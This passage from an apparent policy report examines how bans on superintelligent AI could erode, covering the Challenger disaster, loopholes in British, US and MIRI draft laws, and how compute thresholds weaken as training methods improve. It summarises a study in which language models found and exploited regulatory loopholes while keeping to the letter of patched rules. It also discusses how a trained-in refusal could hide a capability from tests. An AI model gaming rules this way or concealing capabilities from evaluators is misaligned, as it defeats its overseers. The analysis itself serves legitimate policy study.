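Laboratory tasks last about an hour, whereas people in the space shuttle programme had years to get used to a fault. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each such joint had two rubber O-rings about 7 millimetres thick, a primary seal and a secondary one behind it. The original design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching either ring.

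In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known before the launch, and traced the damage from flight to flight.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why they judged it safe to continue |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 1.3 mm | They blamed flaws in the protective putty and changed how they applied it |
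| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and a test ring with 2.4 mm missing still sealed |
| August 1984 | Soot behind a primary ring, so gas had briefly got past it | The amount was small, and the secondary ring was undamaged |
| January 1985 | More soot, behind primary rings in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | They called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
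| April 1985 | A primary ring had failed to seal and lost 4.3 mm, and gas had eroded the secondary ring | They decided that a leak test had missed a bad seal, and raised the test pressure |

In 1981 any erosion counted as an anomaly that needed an explanation, but by 1984 the engineers expected some and asked only whether it was within the calculated limit. When the damage of April 1985 went far beyond that limit, NASA formally barred further launches until someone had dealt with the problem, then waived the bar before each flight. The engineers also kept relying on the secondary ring, although NASA had ruled in 1982 that this ring was not a reliable backup in all conditions.

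Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal something they once saw as a departure from what was safe. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, whereas many earlier accounts had blamed them for knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. Engineers analysed each new finding, wrote down their reasons and presented them at a formal review before the next launch. Schedules and budgets mattered mainly because they shaped what everyone regarded as a reasonable risk.

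The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 12°C, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day, and the engineers had not charted the flights without damage, which would have made the danger of cold clearer. They were also arguing against accepting a risk that their own company had repeatedly certified as acceptable. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the launch went ahead.

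The case is good evidence that competent people can loosen a standard step by step while following every procedure, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Vaughan chose a sequence that ended in disaster, and engineers in many fields accept small faults that never hurt anyone. Not everyone stopped noticing the problem, either. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a seal failure could kill people, and the company set up a team to work on the seals, but shuttle flights continued in the meantime.

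An AI regulator could easily repeat this pattern. Suppose it allowed a model on the condition that the model could not improve other AI systems, and tests then found that it could improve them slightly. Officials might work out how much improvement was tolerable and approve the next model because it fell below that figure. They would also have less evidence than NASA, which could recover the boosters and measure the damage after almost every flight.

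### Language models and legal loopholes

Unlike NASA's engineers, who were not trying to get round their own safety rules, companies under a ban would often be looking for loopholes, and language models could make the search much easier. Wei Liu and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They placed models in simulated settings governed by real past regulations, many of which had loopholes that lawmakers later closed, and rewarded the models for reaching a target. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered about 61 per cent of the known ones, including some that had existed only as theoretical possibilities, and found new ones. When the researchers patched the rules, the models changed their strategies to comply with the new wording while still defeating its purpose.

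The main results came from Qwen3-30B, a small model from 2025 that is much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. It may have recalled some of the loopholes it found, since its training data probably included discussions of famous ones. Recall would not explain the new loopholes, and a company looking for a way round a ban could use either kind.

Good lawyers are currently expensive, which limits how many such arguments a regulator has to answer. If they became much cheaper, dozens of companies could each present a plausible reason why their next training run fell outside the ban, and officials might need weeks to examine each one while the training continued. A ban on general AI might well leave legal research assistants on the market.

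Lawmakers already have two main defences. They can search for gaps before they pass a law and write precise rules to close them, or they can write broad standards that let a court consider the purpose of an arrangement, as general anti-avoidance rules do in tax law. With precise rules, honest companies know what is allowed, but others can search the fixed text for gaps. Broad standards are harder to get around, but companies cannot easily predict how a court will apply them, and courts must decide cases one at a time.

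AI could strengthen both defences. A government could spend months using the best available models to attack a draft law before publishing it, then use them to prepare amendments as new loopholes appeared. It could set up a specialist tribunal to handle large numbers of cases. It could also require a licence for every large training run, which would leave fewer gaps than a list of forbidden ones. But public bodies tend to adopt new technology slowly, companies know their own plans better than any regulator, and a company may need only one successful argument. A working ban would at least slow the race by limiting how capable the companies' models could become, but if it started to erode, the companies would gain better tools for eroding it further.

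### From students to regulators and states

The experiments on dots and faces are good at isolating how recent cases affect a person's judgement of the next one. Someone who processes hundreds of similar applications might be subject to the same effect. But the participants worked alone, had little at stake and could not look up their earlier decisions, whereas a regulator has files, colleagues and courts. NASA also had files and colleagues, but its standards still slipped, partly because each review started from what the last one had accepted.

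In these experiments, one person also sees the whole sequence, but few officials would see the whole of a thirty-year ban. Each new head of the agency would inherit the current rules as a starting point, so the standard could move a long way without any individual's judgement shifting. None of these experiments tested what happens when one overseer hands over to another.

They are even weaker evidence about how states behave. The defender in Fearon's model notices every concession, understands where the series leads and still gives way. A government might likewise see that an exemption weakened a treaty and accept it to protect a trade deal or an alliance. Sharper perception or better training for officials would not help in that case.

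An agency could test its own consistency, though, by removing the names and dates from a few old applications each year and mixing them in with the new ones. If officials in the tenth year approved an application that their predecessors had refused in the first, they would know that the standard had moved and could ask whether they had learned something that justified the change.

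## What the draft bans say, and where their wording could give way

An agency that retested old applications would still need a fixed standard, which has to come from the wording of the ban. The three main drafts set different standards. The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The US bill compares AI systems with people and adds a list of warning signs, while the MIRI agreement relies mostly on limits to computing power and research. No government has applied any of these texts, so a close reading can reveal gaps in them but not how often officials or companies would use them.

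### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

ControlAI's draft of the British bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence or human performance. The bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September may word some clauses differently.

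This clause covers a different set of systems from general AI. An assistant that did the work of lawyers, accountants and engineers as well as they do might pose no threat to the army, in which case the clause would not forbid it. A program that could shut down every police radio network might count as superintelligence even if it could do nothing else.

A definition based on a system's effects does not go out of date when developers change their methods. But whether a system meets it depends on the strength of the authorities as well as the strength of the AI. If a system could disable the army's communications in 2027, but the army rebuilt its networks by 2032 so that the same system would fail, it would no longer be a superintelligence in law. It might still be able to cripple hospitals, banks or a country with weaker defences. Each improvement in Britain's defences would raise the level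 of capability that the definition allows.

The meaning of "displace" could also narrow. If ministers let AI systems assign police patrols, draft regulations and screen intelligence, one lawyer could argue that the systems had displaced human authorities, and another that ministers had only delegated some work. The second reading would seem more natural as such delegation became more common.

Proving that a system could overpower the state would be even harder, because nobody can safely test this. The draft therefore also restricts the skills and research that lead towards such a system.

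### Small improvements without a baseline

ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction.

The drafters foresaw that a company might try to get round this by hiring someone to click "approve" before each step. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not stop a skill from counting as independent. The test also concerns what the system can do, so a company could not pass it merely by selling the system with an approval button.

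The draft would make it a crime to set out to produce a "material improvement" in any of these skills. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. But the draft does not specify whether the expert should compare the system with its previous version, the version in use when the law took effect, or the best system already on the market.

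The choice of which earlier version to compare against matters a great deal. Suppose experts regard a 10 per cent gain on a hacking test as meaningful, but not a 5 per cent gain, and a developer releases an update every two months that raises the score by 5 per cent. If each update is compared with the previous version, none is ever a material improvement, even though the score more than quadruples over five years and 30 updates. If each is compared with the version in use when the law took effect, the second update is already a material improvement.

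A ban on improvements is also hard to apply to new models. A developer that retired one model and trained another from scratch might argue that it had not improved anything, while a prosecutor might answer that every skill in the new model is an improvement because the model began with none. If experts used the best system on the market as the baseline, every company could catch up with the leader, and each small improvement by the leader would raise the permitted level for the rest.

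The Home Secretary could partly solve this by regulation, because the draft lets ministers prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement. But that evidence would not be conclusive, and a later Home Secretary could move the baseline from 2027 to 2032 and call the change routine. A court might also treat 30 planned updates as one course of conduct, but a developer that planned only one update at a time would have a plausible defence. Writing a reference date into the Act would be safer, since only Parliament could then change it.

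### Approval as a formality

Another clause forbids automated AI research and development, which the draft treats as a "precursor accelerant", meaning an achievement that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The clause covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy" in work such as forming hypotheses, designing training methods and running experiments.

A system has material autonomy only if nobody has specified or approved its goals, designs or methods before each material stage. Unlike the clause on skills, this one does not require the approval to be more than a formality. A laboratory could let an AI system choose the hypotheses, write the code and run the experiments, as long as an engineer signed off the plan each week. At first the engineer might study each plan closely and reject some. Once the system became a better researcher than the engineer, the sign-off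 would provide little control, but the clause would still allow the work.

This drift occurs in a clause about human behaviour, which contains no number that could go out of date. Excluding "nominal or perfunctory" approval here too would fix much of it. Even without that change, the laboratory would still be barred from materially improving the four precursor skills, but judging whether it had complied would require the missing baseline.

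### Who can change the British rules

Most of the Home Secretary's regulations would follow the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes against them. The Home Secretary could use this procedure to set or relax the precautions developers must take and the thresholds that help to show a material improvement. But adding a fifth precursor skill would need the approval of both Houses.

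Requiring that vote is reasonable because the main offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and a minister should not be able to extend them alone. But it also makes lengthening the list of dangerous skills politically harder than weakening the precautions against them, which over thirty years would favour loosening the ban.

The draft reverses this order in one place. The Home Secretary may add a large supplier of computing power to a public register of monitored companies, but needs a vote in Parliament to remove one. The same rule could apply to precautions, with the quick procedure for tightening them and a vote for relaxing them. The House of Commons has hardly ever rejected either kind of regulation since the 1970s, so a vote would be useful mainly because a minister would have to defend the change in public.

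Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary can set precautions without a vote in Parliament, but must first give Parliament an assessment of how regulated work might lead to a material improvement, how each precaution reduces that risk, and why the precautions together are adequate. A minister who wanted to weaken the precautions would have to give public, written reasons, and an opponent could challenge poor ones in court. But judges tend to defer to ministers on technical and security questions, so they would probably catch careless weakening more often than well-argued weakening.

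The penalties could also weaken. Ministers would set the maximum fine for ignoring the precautions, and a large company could treat a low fine as a business expense. The draft also mistakenly attaches the fine to the subsection on the minister's duty to review the assessment, when the offence is two subsections later. A similar mistake makes it unclear whether adding a new accelerant needs a vote. Parliament can easily correct such mistakes before passing a bill, and courts can often correct obvious ones afterwards, but until then a defendant's lawyers can argue over them.

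A company might also move its work abroad. The offences apply if a "substantial part" of the steps in a project takes place in Britain, and those steps include organisation as well as computing. Someone who ran a foreign training project entirely from London would therefore risk prosecution. But a company could move its computers, then its engineers and then its managers, until the part left in Britain was no longer substantial.

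### Research and the armed forces

The draft's wording on exemptions is much firmer. A person who intentionally works towards superintelligence cannot escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A drug company, for example, could not defend building a forbidden system as a by-product of its search for new antibiotics.

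This rule covers only the intentional offence. The separate offence of recklessness depends partly on whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead. A company could try to argue that the benefits of its research made it reasonable to do so. But the court must presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill. It also gives no credit for extra precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it is built, because the law's purpose is to prevent anyone from building one.

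ControlAI's draft ban also applies to the state. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces, unless Parliament makes clear that it does. The draft states that both the ban and the rules on precursors bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not lawfully build a system that companies were forbidden to build.

The part that deals with penalties, inspections and orders to suspend work does not say that it binds the Crown. A court might therefore decide that a defence laboratory had to obey the ban but did not have to admit an inspector. Adding a sentence that binds the Crown would settle that legal question. But any inspector would still need authorisation from the Home Secretary, who sits in the same cabinet as the Defence Secretary and might be reluctant to give it.

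### The US comparison with people

The sponsors of the US bill narrowed its main definition before they introduced it on 23 September. In the early-September summary by Sanders and Casar, superintelligence included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability.

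Under the earlier wording, an AI system that equalled trained professionals at everything would have counted as a superintelligence and been permanently banned. Under the later wording, it would count as one only if it also met another test in the bill. The change moved general AI largely out of the permanently forbidden category and into one that a federal department could license. No ban was in force, so this was not erosion, but it shows how much a ban's scope can depend on a word or two.

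To apply the phrase "most domains or tasks", a regulator would need a list of tasks to count. Suppose it tests a system on 100 tasks and the system beats people at 60, so it counts as a superintelligence. The regulator then adds 30 tasks missing from the first list, such as calming an angry customer face to face, and the system fails all of them. It now beats people at 60 out of 130 tasks, or 46 per cent, and becomes legal. The regulator might have had good reasons for adding each of the new tasks.

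Officials would also have to decide which people to compare an AI system with. An average adult would set a much lower limit than a leading specialist. If they chose specialists who use AI tools, the limit would rise whenever the tools improved, and the ban would permit increasingly capable systems.

A second definition in the bill covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It needs no list of tasks, but it is at least as hard to test as the British definition, and a system might have to be far more capable to meet it. For example, a system that could take over one country might still be unable to disempower humanity as a whole.

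### Six precursor traits

The US bill also forbids systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits it says "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, as Reason quotes it, is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get past restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

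According to Reason, the prohibition bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside their own company. This closes a gap in many product laws, because a developer could not avoid the ban by keeping its most capable model for its own engineers.

Reason's main complaint is this same breadth. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built, because a system that automates research meets the first test however officials interpret "greatly".

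Some of the other traits might cover even more software. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and software that rewrites part of its own code to run faster modifies its own functions. The sponsors presumably do not want to ban either, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and could leave room for medical breakthroughs. Officials would have to reconcile that intention with the text, probably by ruling that some kinds of deception or self-modification did not count.

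The first such rulings would be sensible, but they would also establish that the list need not be read literally. A company could then argue that if a poker program does not count as deceiving people, its coding assistant should not count as automating research. Courts might also read the list narrowly, because American judges often resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and people who broke this law could face up to 20 years in prison.

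A ban could also be weakened if it covers only systems that show a trait, and not those that have it without showing it. Reason and Roll Call both describe a ban on systems that "display" the listed traits. A developer could train a model to refuse requests for hacking, so that it did not display the skill in ordinary tests, even though a little more training could restore it. The sponsors' early summary dealt with this problem for superintelligence, which it defined to include any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Applying those words to every precursor trait would make it harder for developers to hide a skill instead of removing it.

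Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill might attract more votes, but it would depend heavily on a term that the original bill uses only once and never defines. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Some people would already call that recursive self-improvement, while others would reserve the term for a laboratory with no human researchers. A ban that used the narrower definition might not apply until most of the change had happened.

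### The pause and the new department

Below the level of the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which Stan describes as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

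Usefully, the pause would continue by default if Congress refused to fund the department or a president left its posts empty. In most of the drift this report describes, by contrast, the rules weaken when nobody acts. Companies would therefore have a strong interest in getting the department running quickly, but they would care just as much about who ran it.

The department would write the safety rules, with only advice from an expert board. Its head would serve in the president's cabinet, so a president who wanted faster development could appoint someone who shared that aim. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Under such a president, the department could end the pause with lax rules and then grant charters one at a time. It would also be responsible for enforcing the permanent ban, which would remain in place.

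In the sponsors' summary, the ban applies to any "person or entity", with no mention of an exception for research or defence. That wording might still not bind the federal government, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes it unless Congress indicates otherwise. If Congress wanted the ban to cover the Pentagon and the national laboratories, it would be wise to name them, as ControlAI's draft names the Crown.

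The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They could define its terms in the new version, but others could also try to narrow them.

### Numbers in place of definitions

The MIRI agreement relies on two compute thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the agreement's limits don't depend on that phrase. If they did, a developer could escape them by finding one task at which its system was poor.

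A numerical limit avoids many arguments over wording. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model is "smarter than humans" can usually agree roughly how much computing went into it. The MIRI limit is also a tenth of the threshold for the US pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both would exceed the MIRI limit, but neither would count as advanced AI under the US pause.

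Scher and colleagues expect governments to be able to change the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. They keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can respond quickly, though other governments could later join the United States and China on the governing council. A small council could also change the thresholds through a private bargain. For example, Washington might accept a higher training limit in return for a trade concession from Beijing, and governments outside the council would have little say.

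The band between the two thresholds gives some protection. Officials would approve and monitor runs a hundred times smaller than the prohibited ones, so they could see what developers were achieving with modest amounts of compute. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to automate AI research, officials would have evidence that the 10^24 limit was too high. The council would still have to agree to lower it.

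Under a separate rule, states would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but about two weeks to reach 10^22. An unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, though a prohibited run would be too slow to be practical.

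This limit measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so faster chips do not automatically loosen it, as they would if officials counted chips. But someone would have to write the formula for converting other chips into H100s. Newer chips often perform best on low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits per number, and a formula based on older arithmetic would understate their power. A dispute over such a formula would attract little attention outside the industry.

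### What counts as training, and as dangerous research

The MIRI agreement also depends on the difference between training a new model and running an existing one (inference). It would let people keep using current, safe AI. The models that count as "current" would get stronger every year until governments signed, so a treaty that took effect in 2028 might permit models much stronger than those its drafters knew in 2025. A published list of approved models would fix the baseline at signature.

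The line between training and running is not always clear either. Suppose a permitted model spends a month writing millions of practice problems, and a developer then trains a smaller model on them. The run may stay below the threshold if officials count only the second stage, but far exceed it if they also count the month of writing. The developer could reasonably argue that the first stage was ordinary use of a legal product.

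The agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train large models on scattered, ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be narrow and expect them to be enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Much useful work would be close to what the ban forbids. A hospital team that halved the cost of training a model on medical scans might find that its method works just as well for general assistants. Officials could allow the project because of its purpose or forbid it because of its likely effects. If they gradually came to judge by purpose, whistleblowers couldn't help, because the researchers would have nothing unlawful to report.

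One remedy would be a whitelist, which would forbid every new method until officials had examined and approved it, whereas a blacklist leaves new methods legal until officials notice them. Researchers would put pressure on officials by submitting a steady stream of small variations and complaining about delays, but each addition to the whitelist would leave a record of who approved it.

The exemptions for specific applications are looser. Those for medical systems and self-driving vehicles each name a field, which sets some limit on what an applicant can plausibly request. Another exemption, for any other activity that officials judge safe, has no such limit and would probably produce most of the requests over thirty years. The drafters could require a vote by the member governments to add each new field, while leaving officials free to approve individual projects within fields already on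 the list.

### Whether to define the result or the warning signs

These drafts reflect a wider disagreement about what a ban should define. It could define the result people fear, such as a system that could disempower humanity, or earlier signs, such as skill at hacking or AI research.

A ban that prohibits a result rather than a method is easy to explain and covers methods that nobody has invented yet. But nobody can apply it with confidence to a system that is still in training. Developers would not know where to stop, regulators would not know when to intervene, and a prosecutor might have to prove that a system could overthrow a government even though it had never done so. Many people who call for a ban have been vague about where developers would have to stop, and a law has to be more exact than a campaign. Some campaigners have responded by asking for a halt at the present level of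 capability, which is easier to measure.

Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a supporter's petition, relays a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act. The first point is right, since courts routinely decide whether a driver was careless or a medicine was unsafe. But they usually do so after many similar cases, whereas a superintelligence ban would have no case history and might not survive its first serious mistake. The second point is a good argument for acting early, which in practice means looking for warning signs.

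Warning signs are easier to test, and they allow officials to act before the feared system exists. But a broad list of them also covers products that people already rely on, a drawback that Reason's criticism illustrates, because useful systems acquire hacking and research skills well before anyone would call them superintelligent. A government would have to either enforce the list fully and anger millions of users or make exceptions from the first day.

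A supporter of the US bill could answer that it is meant to catch today's systems. If current models can already automate research, a ban that spared them would come too late. That position is consistent, but it requires a government willing to take such tools away from the companies that use them. Casar's assurance that much AI would stay legal suggests that even the sponsors would compromise somewhere. A ban that demands less at the start leaves officials with fewer compromises to make later, although one that demands too little may not prevent anything.

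People can also design products to get around a detailed list. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, defined many of them partly by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold similar rifles. An AI developer could likewise split a forbidden skill between two products, one that finds weaknesses in software and another that writes code to exploit them.

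ControlAI's draft combines the two approaches: its central prohibition is on a result, and it uses a list of precursor skills as an early warning. This is probably better than relying on either alone, because a developer that found a way around the list could still be charged with the general offence. The draft would work better still if the skills had fixed tests and a fixed starting date. Officials could update the tests as they became outdated, provided they ran the old and new tests on the same reference models to show that the standard had not changed.

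### "AGI" and "superintelligence" in public use

The meanings of the terms are changing while drafters argue over how to define them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for what this report calls general AI. According to the Resistbot petition sent to Congress on 10 September, OpenAI's president had just declared that the world was in the AGI era.

Later that month, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Roll Call, which reported the remark, explained that superintelligence usually refers to theoretical AI beyond AGI, and that AGI is itself theoretical. Within two weeks, people had described AGI as both already here and still to come, and had used "superintelligence" to mean both a distant possibility and the whole AI industry.

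None of this would directly change a law that defined its own terms. A judge applying the US bill would use the bill's definition, whatever a president called the technology. Undefined terms are easier to erode, because courts usually give them their ordinary meaning, as do governments when interpreting treaties. If companies spent ten years using "recursive self-improvement" to advertise software that tuned its own settings, they could later argue that the term in a ban did not have the meaning its drafters intended.

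The political effects could be larger. If people come to believe that AGI has arrived and life has gone on much as before, a warning about AGI will sound exaggerated, even if it was about a far more capable system. If every chatbot is called a superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on chatbots. Ministers would then find it easier to defend a narrow interpretation of the ban, and many voters would see that interpretation as common sense.

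Drafters can protect a ban by using popular terms only in its title. The operative clauses could refer instead to measured abilities, amounts of compute and named reference models, which change meaning less easily. The MIRI agreement comes closest to this, but its precise compute limit will go out of date unless governments keep lowering it.

Each of the drafts has at least one clause that the others could usefully borrow.

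| Draft | Weakest clause against erosion | Strongest clause against erosion |
|---|---|---|
| British bill, in ControlAI's draft | "Material improvement" has no fixed baseline, so many small gains could each be lawful | Benefits, voluntary codes and other research purposes are no defence to intentional development |
| US bill | The list of precursor traits catches AI already in use, so officials would have to start by narrowing it | The ban on precursor systems covers possession, funding and internal use as well as sale |
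| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Officials can exempt any other activity they judge safe, in some cases above the compute limit | Officials must approve and monitor training runs a hundred times smaller than the prohibited ones |

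## How a fixed threshold loosens as methods improve

A compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft is a fair proxy for capability at any one time, because among models built with similar methods and data, those with more training compute are usually more capable. But the same limit allows more capable models as researchers find better designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways to train. Miotti (2023) proposed the same 10^24 FLOP limit two years before MIRI did, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, but called the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and expected governments to lower them.

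### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure better methods is to find an old model and a new one that perform equally well. If the new one took a quarter of the compute to train, methods have become four times as efficient. Exact matches are rare, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to data on more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Their starting point was

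L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

Ho and colleagues then added the effect of time. In their version, a 2020 model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so combining the yearly growth in "effective" size and "effective" text gives the yearly growth in effective compute.

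"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which is the source of the usual threefold figure. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, and it is based on how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to skills such as hacking.

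### Why the estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues' rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years, although they never observed a gain that large directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Adding others from the published literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

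The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading systems have, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they tested.

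Other recent estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that sources differ by a factor of ten.

Some of this disagreement would persist even with perfect data, because the rate depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. An official who wanted to leave a compute limit unchanged could choose the second comparison and defend it honestly.

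### Five years under a fixed limit

Suppose governments adopt the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and its monitoring line of 10^22, and leave both unchanged. At the threefold annual rate, a legal run after five years could match a run that used 3^5, or 243, times as much compute at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation with Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate and the faster one from *From AGI to ASI*.

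| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute a legal run is worth after five years, relative to the start | Limit that would hold capability constant | Time until that limit passes below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 41 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 years |

The last column matters most for inspectors, because once the limit that would hold capability constant drops below 10^22, a developer can match the models the treaty originally forbade without asking permission. Hardware controls also weaken. After five years of threefold annual progress, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could match a 10^24 FLOP run from the first year in about six days instead of four years. Barnett expects compute controls would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single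 consumer chip was enough.

These figures assume that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better methods help small runs less, and the six-day figure is too pessimistic. This gives little reassurance about runs near the limit, because 10^24 FLOP is well above the scale at which they estimate gains of more than a thousandfold.

The fastest estimates are hard to use. If methods improved sixtyfold a year for five years, the limit would have to fall to about 10^15 FLOP to keep pace, which a single H100 can perform in roughly one second. Five years is too far to extrapolate, but even one year at that rate would require lowering the limit most of the way to the monitoring line.

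### Whether a ban on research would stop the drift

Supporters of a ban can reply that the past rate of improvement came from free research, which the MIRI draft would restrict. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcement might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed.

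The compute limit would itself help slow the improvement of methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods which help only at large scale are hard to recognise in small experiments, so researchers who could not run large ones might never discover them. If all this cut progress to 1.3-fold a year, a legal run after five years would match one using only 3.7 times as much compute at the start.

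But a slow average rate can include sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute (range 3 to 46). One discovery of that size would turn the 3.7 into about 27. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, work that a ban on general AI would probably have allowed.

Trends can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute and new data may explain part of this, so methods did not necessarily improve seven times as fast. But a council that had based its limit on the earlier trend would have had only months to notice the change and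 respond.

AI systems that can do research would weaken such restrictions further, because interviews with human scientists would no longer reveal most of the work. Tadepalli modelled whether AI research by AI could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers, and it did in 49 per cent of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The result depends heavily on his assumptions, but it suggests that drift could speed up under a treaty that left good research systems in use.

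Unlike a bad exemption, which governments can repeal, a better method cannot be withdrawn once researchers know it. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Capability that a training limit does not count

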